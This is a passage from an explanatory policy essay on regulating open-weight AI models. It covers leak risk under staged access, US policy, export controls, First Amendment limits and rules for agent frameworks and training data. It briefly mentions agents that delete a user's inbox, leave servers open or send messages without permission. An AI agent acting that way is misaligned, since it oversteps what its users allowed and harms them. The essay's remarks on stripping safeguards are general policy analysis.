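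Özcan and colleagues cite medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give vetted researchers sensitive data under security rules, as a precedent for approved access. But a medical leak mainly harms the people in the database, while leaked weights permanently give everyone access to a dangerous model. If 200 research groups hold the weights, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights on 4chan about a week later.

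Sandboxes avoid most of this danger because the weights never leave the server. They suit a researcher who wants to study how a model responds to unusual training, but a clinic that chose an open model to keep patients' records on its own machines would have much the same problem with a sandbox as with a hosted kit.

### The argument in the United States

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. While the order was in force, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, partly because the administration saw strategic value in having other countries build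 on American ones. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models.

That strategic argument has become stronger as Chinese models have spread. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, suggest that worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries depend on whose technology. If American companies stopped publishing good weights, a clinic in Brazil that wanted a local chatbot would probably download a Chinese model, which would make the clinic safer only if that model were safer than the American one.

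National interest can also be a reason to keep weights closed. Özcan and colleagues thought the United States might eventually encourage open release below some level of ability while protecting the most advanced models as strategic assets. Such a policy could closely resemble a safety tier, but its threshold would depend on what gives the country an advantage. A model that excels at designing computer chips might stay secret even though it wouldn't help a terrorist. The government might still allow the release of a model that is good at fraud, because every country already has one.

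China faces a similar choice. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights, and that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they didn't stop those releases. We can infer little from this about what they would tolerate from a more capable model. Some restraint is already coming from the companies. Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网.

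### Five options

| Option | Harm it could reduce | Cost to research and competition | If one country acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | None directly, though open models can help defenders | None at first, though a disaster could bring harsher rules | Nothing to enforce |
| Conditions before release | Deliberate misuse; some mistakes, if test results reach builders | Delay and testing costs, which weigh most on small developers | Works for its own companies, and partly for foreign ones that do business there |
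| Staged access | Misuse by people who fail the vetting | Shuts out hobbyists and many small companies | Works until somebody leaks the weights |
| Licences for releasers | Releases by careless or unqualified developers | Favours large companies that can afford lawyers | Foreign developers can still publish |
| Ban above a set level of ability | Deliberate misuse of the most capable models | Ends local use and much outside research on those models | Works until an equal model appears abroad |

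All these options except the first mainly target malicious builders or careless releasers. They would do little about the clinic's outdated leaflets or an agent that deletes a user's inbox, because those harms don't require an unusually capable model. Pre-release conditions could help if they made publishers explain how common kinds of fine-tuning affect safety, but a rule that covers only catastrophic abilities wouldn't require that.

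The case for a ban depends heavily on how soon someone else would publish an equivalent model. Suppose an American company could release a dangerous model in January, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one in June. An American ban would delay the danger by five months. Defenders could use that time to fix software the model can attack, which might help a lot if hosted models were already finding the flaws. Five months would help much less against a biological weapon. If China also restricted release, the delay could last until a developer in a third country caught up.

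Under a ban, researchers would lose the chance to examine the model's internal workings, and companies that sell hosted models would lose some of their cheapest competitors. Those companies therefore have a commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of open weights, while companies that publish open weights have a commercial reason to understate the dangers.

Licences would let a regulator reject a developer with a poor safety record. But unless the regulator could judge a model's dangers better than the developer can, it would mostly be checking paperwork. Licensing might also push small developers to build on models from countries that don't require licences.

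Another way to impose conditions is a safe harbour, which would protect a developer from some lawsuits if it completed agreed tests and published the results. This would give developers a reason to test without banning open release. Lawmakers would have to choose the tests carefully, because a developer that passed them would have less reason to look for other dangers. Someone hurt by a model that passed might also have nobody to sue.

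Requiring models to meet conditions before release seems the most reasonable starting point. Staged access could then be reserved for the few models that fail those conditions but are valuable to science. This depends on whether testers can recognise a dangerous model. If they usually can't, the choice is closer to either accepting the danger or banning releases on fairly weak evidence.

### Export controls

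A country can require export licences to try to keep technology from rivals. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, and American export law generally doesn't restrict published software. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

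Even if it had lasted, the rule would mainly have stopped companies from transferring unpublished weights to foreign users. It wouldn't have stopped a company from publishing its weights, and after publication an export licence has no purpose, because people abroad already have the file and can share it. The rule also couldn't have restricted weights that a Chinese company trained in China.

Controls on advanced chips make it harder for foreign companies to train leading models, so they could delay the first dangerous open model from abroad. They don't stop people from adapting a model after its release, because that takes so little computing power that an attacker could rent the machines in almost any country.

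Licence terms can't make up for this. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. DeepSeek mainly uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files, so DeepSeek has even fewer terms to enforce.

### Is publishing weights free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts have extended some of this protection to computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a licence before he could publish the source code of his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999. The court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held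 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

This protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was a form of speech but allowed the order because it was aimed at what the program did.

Model weights don't fit the argument in *Junger* very well, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, but people don't read a model's 14 billion weights that way. A defender of publication could reply that researchers study weights to understand how models work, and that a scientist who publishes them is sharing a result. A judge who followed *Corley* might accept this and still allow a restriction aimed at a model's ability to break into computers.

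American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require the government's permission to publish, so a licensing system or a ban would be harder to defend than a duty to test a model and report the results. A safe harbour would be even easier to defend, because a developer could decline it and publish anyway. Strong evidence of a particular danger would help the government in each case. A ban on publishing any model above a certain size would be hard to justify if most models of that size proved harmless.

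### Rules for weights and rules for the other tools

DeepSeek's levels, the tiers in *Beyond the Binary* and the withdrawn American export rule all apply to weights. They leave out most agent frameworks and training code, which builders also need. Özcan and colleagues give reasons for concentrating on weights. Training an advanced model is extremely expensive, so withholding the weights keeps the model from people who couldn't train their own. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't get the weights back.

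The cost argument doesn't apply to agent frameworks. Peter Steinberger made the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project, so if a government had blocked its release, another programmer could probably have built something similar soon. A ban on publishing a framework would also be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing weights, because a framework is source code that people write and read.

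The other two reasons partly apply. Builders can turn off a framework's safeguards even more easily than a model's, often by changing one setting, and nobody can recall old copies of the framework. But if the framework relies on a hosted model, the company running that model can cut off a dangerous user, which it can't do when the weights are on the user's own machine.

A test of a framework's dangerous abilities would also miss most of the harm that OpenClaw users reported. The program needed no knowledge of viruses to leave a server open or send messages without permission. Safe defaults and quick security fixes address those problems directly, without restricting publication. The EU's rules on the security of digital products are closer to this approach than DeepSeek's levels are.

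Frameworks still matter for decisions about weights, because a better framework can make the same model more dangerous. According to 刘, DeepSeek recognises that risk depends on the resources a model can use and the setting it works in, as well as its abilities. Testers should therefore use the best framework they can find. Otherwise, a government that regulated only weights would approve models based on tests with tools that people will soon replace.

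Most training code is a poor target for restrictions. The clinic's recipe for training a model on leaflets is much the same as the recipe for training one on virology papers, so a ban on it would affect nearly everyone who adapts a model. The case for restricting training data depends more on what the data contains. Özcan and colleagues warn that releasing a model's code and data along with its weights gives attackers more to work with. This is little reason to withhold a collection of general instructions, but a much better reason to withhold a carefully chosen set of texts on making viruses more dangerous. Those texts are expensive to assemble and would save an attacker most of the work of restoring what a developer had filtered out, so the reasons for withholding advanced weights apply well to them.

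They also apply to add-on files that restore a dangerous ability. DeepSeek's committee would never see an add-on that a stranger made for a DeepSeek model, and a rule based on training compute would not cover it, because training one takes so little computing power. The sites that host models are in a better position to catch it, though the makers of banned celebrity models uploaded many of them elsewhere.
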